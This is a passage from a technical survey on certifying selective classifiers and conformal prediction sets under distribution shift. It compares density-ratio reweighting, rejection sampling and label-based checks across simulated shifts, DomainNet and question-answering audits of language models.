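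The kernel estimates were still useless because their largest value was nine times the true maximum. The resulting margin of 19.6 points exceeded the 10% allowance, so the method could only return intervals containing every possible value. With the logistic estimates, the method never exceeded a 10% miss rate in 500 runs, but its miss rate was typically 4% to 6%, about half of what the user had allowed. Without a margin, about half of the calibration samples led to too many misses with either estimator, as they would with the true ratios.

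The same could hold for a selective classifier if the errors in its estimated density ratios are unrelated to its mistakes on the inputs it answers, but these results come from a single simulated shift.

### Four datasets with known ratios

Pournaderi also imposed shifts on four standard regression datasets from the UCI repository: wine quality, the age of abalones, the strength of concrete and the output of a power plant. The ratios were known exactly, so the results show the effect of a shift without any error from estimating it. The limit was again a 10% miss rate with 95% confidence.

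Over 1,000 calibration samples per dataset, weighted intervals without a safety margin exceeded the limit 47% to 53% of the time. Rejection sampling exceeded it 2% to 4% of the time, close to the 5% allowed. The weighted quantile with a margin based on the tail average did so in at most 0.3% of samples. The following table shows how much wider the typical interval became than one without a margin:

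| Dataset | Ratio bound | Weighted quantile | Rejection sampling | Rejection sampling, clipped ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 57.6 | 44% | 47% | 35% |
| Abalone | 43.9 | 78% | 94% | 51% |
| Concrete | 7.1 | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Power plant | 13.2 | 9% | 11% | 8% |

The extra interval width depends on more than the ratio bound. The concrete data has the smallest bound but needs much wider intervals than the power plant data, largely because it has only 500 calibration examples. When Pournaderi weakened the shifts so that every bound was 4, the weighted quantile's extra width fell to 7% for wine and 15% for abalone, but only to 42% for concrete.

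Clipping the known ratios helped rejection sampling most when a few inputs had very large ratios, even though the guarantee must account for the resulting bias.

These results reverse the ranking from the fraud test, where direct weighting did better than rejection sampling. Pournaderi also ran the method of Almeida and colleagues with the Hoeffding–Bentkus test, and it gave wider intervals than rejection sampling on all four datasets. With the empirical Bernstein test, its intervals were usually unbounded on three of them. He did not run the betting test that did best in the fraud experiment, so the two studies do not contradict each other. They suggest that the choice of inequality matters at least as much as the choice between weighting and discarding examples.

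Another drawback of rejection sampling, which average widths don't show, is that coverage depends on which calibration examples are randomly selected. In the subgroup case, Pournaderi fixed one set of 5,000 calibration examples and repeated the random selection 300 times. The true set coverage ranged from 93.3% to 98.8% for a target of 95%. The random selection contributed about as much variation in coverage as the randomness in the data.

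Even when the ratios are known, the weighted quantile's margin depends on the tail average, which a user would normally estimate from unlabeled source inputs. In the subgroup case with 5,000 calibration examples, intervals were about 10% wider than those without a margin when the tail average was known exactly, 29% wider when it was estimated from 10,000 unlabeled inputs, and 12% wider when it was estimated from a million. The sample of 10,000 was split in half, and the half used for the final estimate contained only 2.5 members of the subgroup on average.

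### SCoRE and a mild shift in drug discovery

Bai and Jin tested SCoRE on selecting drug candidates without spending too much on inactive ones. The loss is zero for an active compound and, for an inactive one, a score for how hard it is to make. In the dataset they present in most detail, 906 compounds have labels for how easily they pass through a layer of intestinal cells, and 30% of them serve as calibration data.

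One experiment tested SCoRE under an artificial covariate shift based on molecular weight. SCoRE was not given the shift, so it estimated the density ratios with a classifier trained on separate data. On average over 100 random splits, both the marginal and the selective deployment risk stayed within their limits, and SCoRE still selected a useful number of compounds.

The shift was very mild, however. The chance of keeping a compound of molecular weight $M$ for the target was proportional to

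$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-|M-400|/400}},$$

which is 0.5 at a weight of 400 and never reaches 1. The largest density ratio is therefore less than twice the smallest. For compounds lighter than 800, which includes most drugs, the formula stays between 0.5 and 0.73, a factor of less than 1.5. Within that range, the effective sample size cannot fall below 96% of the actual one.

Ignoring such a shift could do only limited damage. If each answer is either right or wrong, a selective risk of 10% on the source could rise to at most 14% on the target, and only if all the mistakes fell on compounds with the largest ratio and all the correct answers on compounds with the smallest. Bai and Jin report only versions of SCoRE for this application, with no unweighted run for comparison, so it is unclear whether the estimated ratios made any difference.

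Other simulations of SCoRE used three more shifts with estimated ratios, 1,000 calibration examples and batches of 100 target inputs. One of these shifts gives more weight to inputs near two points in the input space, and its largest ratio can be about six times its smallest. Average risk stayed within its limits in these simulations too. This is better evidence that SCoRE tolerates estimated ratios, though still for shifts with a simple, known form.

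### Why estimated ratios look harmless in some tests

Estimated ratios did little visible harm in the drug experiment, added a quarter of a percentage point in the fraud test and barely biased Pournaderi's intervals. In the audit, the same kind of estimate led to frequent violations when the method treated it as accurate, and to almost universal refusal otherwise. The size of the shift explains part of the difference, because a reasonable estimator is unlikely to make large errors when all true ratios lie within a factor of 1.5 of one another.

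The refusals result from requiring a proof that covers the worst errors the ratios might contain, whereas the violations in the other three studies reflect errors that actually occurred. In Pournaderi's simulation, the worst-case bias was 4 to 60 times the actual bias.

The plug-in violations have more to do with the type of guarantee. Bai and Jin report average risk, in which good calibration samples offset bad ones, while the audit counts every certified threshold whose risk exceeds the promised limit, however slightly. In the fraud test, the 95th percentile of risk was 0.25 points above the limit. An excess of that size would look negligible in an average, but here it means that more than 5% of the runs exceeded the limit, so the method failed by the audit's standard.

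An invented calculation shows how far the two standards can diverge. Suppose a procedure leaves just enough margin for 5% of calibration samples to break the risk limit, and the true risk of its threshold varies between samples with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The ratios then introduce a bias of 0.25 points that the procedure doesn't know about:

| | Original sample | 25 times as many labels |
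|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the true risk | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| Average risk, relative to the limit | 0.57 points below | 0.09 points above |
| Calibration samples that break the limit | 13% | 80% |

With the original sample, an average guarantee still holds, but the high-probability guarantee fails at more than twice the allowed rate. With 25 times as many labels, the average risk is only slightly over the limit, but four out of five calibration samples lead to an unsafe threshold. This happens because the extra labels shrink the safety margin without changing the bias.

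## Tests on real changes of domain

A researcher can also calibrate a classifier on one existing dataset and test it on another, for instance calibrating on questions about Wikipedia articles and testing on questions about news stories. Nobody designed the shift, so the test includes all the differences between the two datasets. The researcher hides the target labels during calibration and then uses them to measure the actual risk.

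In return, the researcher no longer knows the true density ratios, and the distribution of the label given the input may change as well. If the risk at a certified threshold exceeds the limit, the calibration sample may have been unrepresentative by chance, the estimated ratios may be wrong, the target may contain inputs that the source lacks, or the model may err more often on the same inputs because their labels follow different rules. For example, two teams of annotators may mark different stretches of text as the answer to the same question. Meeting the limit is also hard to interpret, because errors in the ratios can cancel the effect of a change in the labels, or the target may be easier.

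### The target that reweighting assumes

Reweighting changes the mix of inputs, but each input keeps its source label. Almeida and colleagues point out that it therefore controls risk on a hypothetical distribution, which they call aligned. Its inputs come from the target and its labels follow the source:

$$p_{\text{aligned}}(x,y) = p_{\text{target}}(x)\; p_{\text{source}}(y \mid x).$$

Under covariate shift, the aligned distribution is the same as the target distribution. Otherwise the two differ, and their total-variation distance $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For a loss between 0 and 1 averaged over all inputs, a method that keeps the aligned risk below $\alpha$ keeps the target risk below $\alpha + d_{TV}$.

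Selective risk is more fragile. Coverage depends only on the inputs, so it is the same in both distributions and only the error probabilities $\eta$ differ:

$$R_{\text{target}}(\theta) - R_{\text{aligned}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\bigl[\eta_{\text{target}}(X) - \eta_{\text{source}}(X) \,\big|\, \text{answered}\bigr] \le \frac{d_{TV}}{\phi(\theta)}.$$

Dividing by coverage can turn a small change in the labels into a large change in risk. In the running example, suppose that 20% of the model's answers to hard questions above the strict threshold are wrong in the new domain, instead of 8%. These questions are only 12% of all target questions, so the total-variation distance $d_{TV}$ can be as small as 1.44%. But they are 30% of the questions the model answers, so selective risk rises by 3.6 percentage points, from 3.8% to 7.4%, and exceeds the 7% limit. Because the questions, confidence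 scores and density ratios are unchanged, no check on unlabeled data could reveal the problem, and nobody can estimate $d_{TV}$ without target labels.

### DomainNet with the target inside the source

Park and colleagues tested their prediction sets on DomainNet, a collection of images in 345 classes and six styles, such as sketches, paintings and infographics. The source contained all six styles and the target only one. They used a ResNet101 image network and 50,000 labeled source images, and allowed the sets to miss the true label at most 10% of the time, with a failure probability of only 0.001%. The table gives the average miss rate over 100 trials, with the average number of labels per set in parentheses:

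| Target | Unweighted | Weighted conformal | Rejection sampling | Ratio intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 14.2% (13) | 11.6% (19) | 9.7% (28) | 7.8% (40) |
| Paintings | 15.9% (15) | 11.3% (30) | 9.6% (38) | 7.6% (53) |
| Quick drawings | 6.9% (6) | 9.7% (4) | 8.8% (4) | 6.7% (6) |
| Photographs | 7.9% (9) | 8.7% (7) | 8.0% (9) | 6.8% (12) |
| Clip art | 10.5% (10) | 10.1% (11) | 8.0% (19) | 6.0% (26) |
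| Infographics | 36.3% (36) | 11.4% (165) | 8.5% (203) | 7.8% (216) |

On infographics, the unweighted sets missed the true label more than a third of the time. Weighting removed most of the excess misses, but the weighted sets contained about half of all the labels or more. The network misclassified 71% of infographics, so a selective classifier with a 10% risk limit would have to abstain on at least 68% of them.

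Weighted conformal prediction has no margin for unlucky samples, so with correct ratios and unchanged labels its average miss rate should be close to 10%. Its excess of up to 1.6 points is a rough measure of the bias. Rejection sampling used ratios from the same source-or-target classifier, but its average miss rate stayed below 10% for every target, probably because its very small failure probability requires a large safety margin. With 8,000 kept images, the margin would be about 1.4 points, compared with 0.6 points for the more usual failure probability of 5%. The margin protects against sampling error, but here it seems to have offset the bias as well.

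Using intervals for the ratios left a larger margin below the limit, with miss rates of 6.0% to 7.8%. The intervals do not account for changes in the labels, but with this margin the miss rate can stay within the limit despite a modest change. The cruder method, which weights every error by the largest ratio, also stayed within the limit, but its sets contained all 345 labels for clip art and infographics.

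This design is an easier test than a move to a new domain, because the source already contains labeled images in the target's style. A perfect source-or-target classifier would only have to find those images. A hospital with a new scanner has no labeled images from that scanner.

In another experiment, Park and colleagues calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested on versions with 13 kinds of synthetic corruption, such as blur. The true ratios are unknown, as they are in a natural shift. Because the source contained no corrupted images, they first trained the network to represent both kinds of image similarly, and the ratios make sense only in that representation. Unweighted sets missed the true label 12.7% of the time, and weighted conformal sets missed it 11.1% of the time. The interval method missed it 6.1% of the time, with sets that averaged 36 of the 1,000 labels, while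 rejection sampling with the classifier's raw ratios could only return all 1,000 labels.

### How efficient use of data exposes a bias

Almeida and colleagues repeated the DomainNet test with the same network and 10% limit, but with a failure probability of 5%. As in their fraud test, they used kernel mean matching and recorded the 95th percentile of the miss rate over 1,000 calibrations. Here they applied the matching to the network's class scores.

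The percentile stayed within the 10% limit only for photographs and quick drawings. On clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches, weighting brought it closer to the limit than unweighted calibration did, but it remained above 10%. On quick drawings, where the unweighted sets were larger than necessary, weighting made the method less conservative. On photographs, weighting barely helped, and rejection sampling was further from the intended level than unweighted calibration.

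Almeida and colleagues conclude that the covariate shift assumption fails. However, the source includes the target style, so a sketch has the same label whether it counts as source or target. If images in different styles seldom look alike, the assumption roughly holds for the images themselves. It can still fail for the class scores, because a sketch and a photograph may have the same scores, and so get the same weight, even if the network is wrong more often about sketches. Compressing inputs to make density ratios easier to estimate can therefore introduce a change in labeling. Errors in the matching itself may also have contributed.

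Direct weighting produced smaller sets than rejection sampling, but Almeida and colleagues warn that this efficiency can make violations worse. A less efficient method has a larger margin, which can hide an increase in risk from changed labels or a bias from wrong ratios.

Both image studies measure how often prediction sets miss the true label. Neither tests a limit on selective risk.

### Selective question answering before guarantees

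Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) began the study of selective question answering under a change of domain with *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained BERT, an early language model, on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are passages in Wikipedia articles, and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and one of five other datasets. The model's largest softmax probability was a poor basis for deciding which questions to answer because the model was overconfident on the unfamiliar ones.

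Their remedy was a separate classifier that predicts whether an answer is correct. It used the length of the passage and of the answer and the five largest softmax probabilities, and its training examples came from SQuAD and a third dataset that was not part of the test. Averaged over 20 combinations of datasets, the share of questions that the system could answer was:

| Confidence score | At 80% accuracy | At 90% accuracy |
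|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 48% | 21% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD only | 54% | 27% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD and a third dataset | 56% | 29% |
| Perfect ranking | 75% | 67% |

The third dataset helped even though it was not the target. But Kamath and colleagues did not reweight the source or offer a guarantee. The coverages in the table come from the test labels. A user in a new domain would not have those labels and would need another way to find the threshold that gives 80% accuracy.

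### From SQuAD to NewsQA

*Certify or Refuse* tried to provide such a guarantee with reweighting. It calibrated on SQuAD and used NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, as the target. It aimed to answer at least 60% of the target questions with at most 10% of the answers wrong, at a failure probability of 5%. An answer counted as correct if its words overlapped enough with those of the reference answer. The paper tested Llama-3-8B first, then moved to a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under a rule set in advance.

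The procedure with an allowance for ratio errors refused in all 1,000 runs for each model. It used no evaluation labels to reach this decision. Those labels then gave an estimate of the highest coverage possible within the risk limit:

| | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Highest coverage at 10% risk | 5.0% | 20.9% |
| 95% interval | 3.5% to 13.0% | 16.0% to 28.1% |
| Runs certified by the plug-in method | 99.9% | 0.1% |
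| Selective risk in those runs | 27.8% | 21.9% |

Even with a 20% risk limit, the estimate for DeepSeek was only 52.5%. Neither model came near the operator's 60% floor, so the refusals were almost certainly right.

These refusals are weak evidence that the procedure can distinguish good thresholds from bad ones, because it also issued no certificate in nearly all of the simulated settings where known ratios led to one. For DeepSeek, the risk test failed at all 64 thresholds under each of 11 choices of histogram, ratio bound and related settings, so removing the coverage floor would not have produced a certificate. Yet the evaluation labels suggest that this model could have answered about a fifth of the questions within the risk limit. A valid but impractically large allowance would explain the failures as well as a lack of safe thresholds would.

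The plug-in method has the opposite problem. With Llama, it certified in almost every run, but the actual risk was 2.8 times the limit. The method estimated from reweighted SQuAD errors that at most 10% of the answers would be wrong, so it was off by at least 18 percentage points. The audit cannot show how much of this gap came from poor ratios, a change in the labels, or news questions with no counterpart in SQuAD. With DeepSeek, the method certified in only one run, and the risk in that run also exceeded the limit. Pooling the counts for both models would have hidden this difference between them.

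### Carrying thresholds over without weights

Other studies test thresholds moved to a new domain without reweighting. Kotte calibrated open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families on one dataset and ran them on another. The tasks were to find names in text and to answer factual questions, with a 10% limit on the average loss among answered inputs. The loss exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 transfers, and in the other two, the models abstained on nearly every input.

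Kotte argues that reweighting could not have helped either. The models' losses without abstention ranged from 40% to 84% on the targets, so any method that met the limit would have had to abstain on at least 33% to 82% of inputs. This rules out high coverage but does not show that the 14 violations were inevitable. If the ratios had been accurate and the labels unchanged, reweighting would have shown the higher loss and led to stricter thresholds or refusals. Kotte did not test this, so we do not know how many violations reweighting would have prevented.

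Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, study small language models that choose from a list of options, for instance to route a customer's message. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B and certified thresholds by fixed-order testing on labeled data from familiar tasks and two additional datasets. They then ran the models in nine shifted settings, with three random seeds each. Of these 27 tests per model, the following numbers exceeded a 10% selective risk:

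| Rule for answering | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Learned score, certified threshold | 5 | 3 |
| Largest probability, certified threshold | 15 | 5 |
| Prediction set with one label | 14 | 9 |

Both certified rules used the same calibration data and test, so the difference between them comes from the score. The learned score also accounts for the number of options and how close the top two are. With a single cutoff on the largest probability, the smaller model answered too many questions in settings with long lists of options. The one-label rule did badly because high set coverage does not limit errors among sets with one label, with or without a shift. It answered the most inputs, 54% and 74%, compared with 38% and 56% for the learned score.

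Only three of the nine settings are real changes of domain: banking requests, financial tweets and general-knowledge exam questions. The others change the class frequencies, add requests that fit no option, or rearrange and reword the options. Changing class frequencies usually also changes the distribution of the label given the input, so accurate density ratios would not fully correct for it. The counts also repeat the same test items across seeds, so they describe these settings rather than estimate a general failure rate.

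On the banking requests and tweets, 30% to 60% of the smaller model's decisions were wrong even among the 5% with the highest confidence. No weights could have produced a useful confidence threshold at a 10% limit. Saeed and colleagues also chose the threshold for each input according to its distance from familiar data, but this made little difference to the number of violations.

### Embedding weights on exam questions

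Reweighting text needs a representation with fewer dimensions than the text itself. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) converted each question into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then estimated the density ratios with a classifier that separates source from target questions. They tested the method on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with 17 subjects as domains. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another for all 272 ordered pairs, using 16 open models, including Llama-2, Mistral-7B and several Qwen models.

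The aim was 90% set coverage. With every model, unweighted sets fell short of this for some pairs, and with several models they fell short for more than half. Weighting raised the median coverage for all 16 models and reduced the number of severe shortfalls, but it made the sets modestly larger. Coverage was still below 90% for some pairs.

Part of the improvement may come from extra caution rather than better weights. Ordinary weighted conformal prediction gives the test input's weight to an infinite score. Lin and colleagues replace this weight with the largest weight in the calibration sample, which prevents a single unusual question from forcing the set to include every answer. They show that the infinite score's share of the total weight then lies between $1/(n_{\text{eff}}+1)$ and $1/(\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}+1)$. For an effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ of 100, the share is between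 1% and 9%. At 9%, the cutoff would lie near the 99th percentile of the weighted calibration scores instead of the 90th.

Lin and colleagues find that coverage improved most on the pairs where unweighted sets did worst, and take this as evidence that the method adapts to the shift. But larger shifts also tend to make the weights more uneven, which lowers the effective sample size and enlarges the sets. The same pattern could therefore appear even if the weights identified relevant questions poorly. Lin and colleagues varied the size of this added weight from zero to five times the default, and judged that the default balanced coverage and set size well.

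Their theorem makes no assumption about how the domains differ. If $\pi_i$ is calibration example $i$'s share of the total weight, then

$$\text{set coverage} \ge 1 - \alpha - \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}[\pi_i\, d_i],$$

where $d_i$ is the total-variation distance between the joint distributions of the scores before and after example $i$ trades places with the test example. This differs from the bound based on the aligned distribution, which adds nothing when covariate shift holds. Here $d_i$ can be positive even with perfect ratios and unchanged labels, simply because questions in the two subjects differ in difficulty. The sum also depends on the target's scores, which nobody can calculate without labels. The theorem therefore identifies what could go wrong but does not give a user a coverage level to rely on.

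### Few tests of the full guarantee

The language-model studies differ in whether they reweight and in what they try to control:

| Study | Language models | Reweights source labels | Quantity tested on the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues | BERT | No | Coverage at a given accuracy |
| *Certify or Refuse* | Llama-3-8B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Yes | Selective risk and coverage floor |
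| Kotte | Qwen2.5, Gemma-3, Ministral | No | Average loss among answers |
| Saeed and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B and 4B | No | Selective risk |
| Lin and colleagues | 16 open models | Yes | Set coverage |

Of these studies, only *Certify or Refuse* tests a reweighted guarantee on selective risk. It does so on one pair of datasets, and its valid procedure never certified a threshold. None of the studies shows a language model answering a useful share of questions in a real new domain under such a guarantee. Theory is further along. Bai and Jin prove a weighted guarantee for selective deployment risk, but they used an artificial shift in their drug-discovery test. Much current work on language models does not account for shift. Wang and colleagues, for example, cite selective question answering under domain shift as a motivation for learned abstention, but their guarantees require calibration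 and test data from the same distribution.

The models are also mostly small or several generations old. A stronger model makes fewer errors and so can answer more questions within the limit, as switching from Llama to DeepSeek showed. But density ratios may not be easier to estimate for its inputs, and labels may not depend on inputs in the same way in both domains.

### What a small labeled sample can detect

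Unlabeled target inputs can reveal a drop in coverage, a kind of input missing from the source, or ratios that fail to reproduce known target averages. Showing that the model is wrong more often on familiar-looking inputs requires target labels, though a modest number can be enough.

A user who has certified a threshold at a 10% risk limit by reweighting can check it by labeling 100 inputs chosen at random from those the classifier answers in the new domain. If the true risk were 10%, 16 or more errors would occur only about 4% of the time, so the user could reasonably set an alarm at 16. At Llama's risk of 27.8% in the NewsQA audit, this alarm would go off more than 99% of the time. Even 50 labels, with an alarm at 10 errors, would detect a failure of that size about nine times in ten.

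The absence of an alarm does not show that the threshold is safe. With 100 labeled answers, the exact binomial test at $\delta = 5\%$ certifies a 10% limit only if at most 4 are errors. With 5 to 15 errors, the sample neither certifies the threshold nor gives strong evidence against it. A small excess over the limit is much harder to detect than a large one. In the changed version of the running example, where the true risk is 7.4% and the limit is 7%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 25,000 labeled answers.

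A user who wants a guarantee and not just an alarm can choose a single threshold with the reweighted source data, then test it on the target labels at the full $\delta$. Bourigault and colleagues used their development sample in a similar way. The strict threshold in the running example has a true risk of 3.8% under covariate shift, and would typically pass a test against a 7% limit with about 190 labeled answers. Inputs on which the classifier abstains need no labels. The guarantee holds even if the ratios are inaccurate or the labels have changed, because poor weights can only lead to a bad choice of threshold, which the test usually rejects. A user who tries another threshold after a failure must correct for the additional test or get fresh labels.

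Target labels can also help to explain a failure. In the changed example, the user could label 50 answered hard questions. About 4 would be wrong at the source's error rate of 8%, compared with about 10 at the new rate of 20%. A test at the 5% level would detect this change about four times in five. If the error rate within each kind of question matched the source's, an error in the estimated mix would be the more likely cause. This check works only if the user can recognize the relevant kinds and the mix within each kind has not changed.

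A one-time check covers only the distribution its labels came from, and the target distribution can keep changing. Kotte tested a method that adjusts the threshold whenever the label for an answered input becomes known. In tests that used the order of the data to simulate gradual change, the method reduced the number of settings with violations from 15 of 25 to 1. On transfers between datasets, it failed in 14 of 16 cases at all seven adjustment speeds, as often as a fixed threshold. A monitor that also received labels for the inputs it declined had no violations on the same 16 transfers, but Kotte reports high coverage for it (65% to 97%) only on easier data.

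Kotte proves that the additional labels are necessary if the target may change in any way. Labels on answered inputs show how the model has done so far, but it may get all the next inputs it answers wrong. A changing target can therefore push any procedure that has only these labels, and still answers some of the time, over the limit. If the target stays fixed, labels on answered inputs are enough to test a threshold, so the user has to judge how long that will last and when to draw a new sample.
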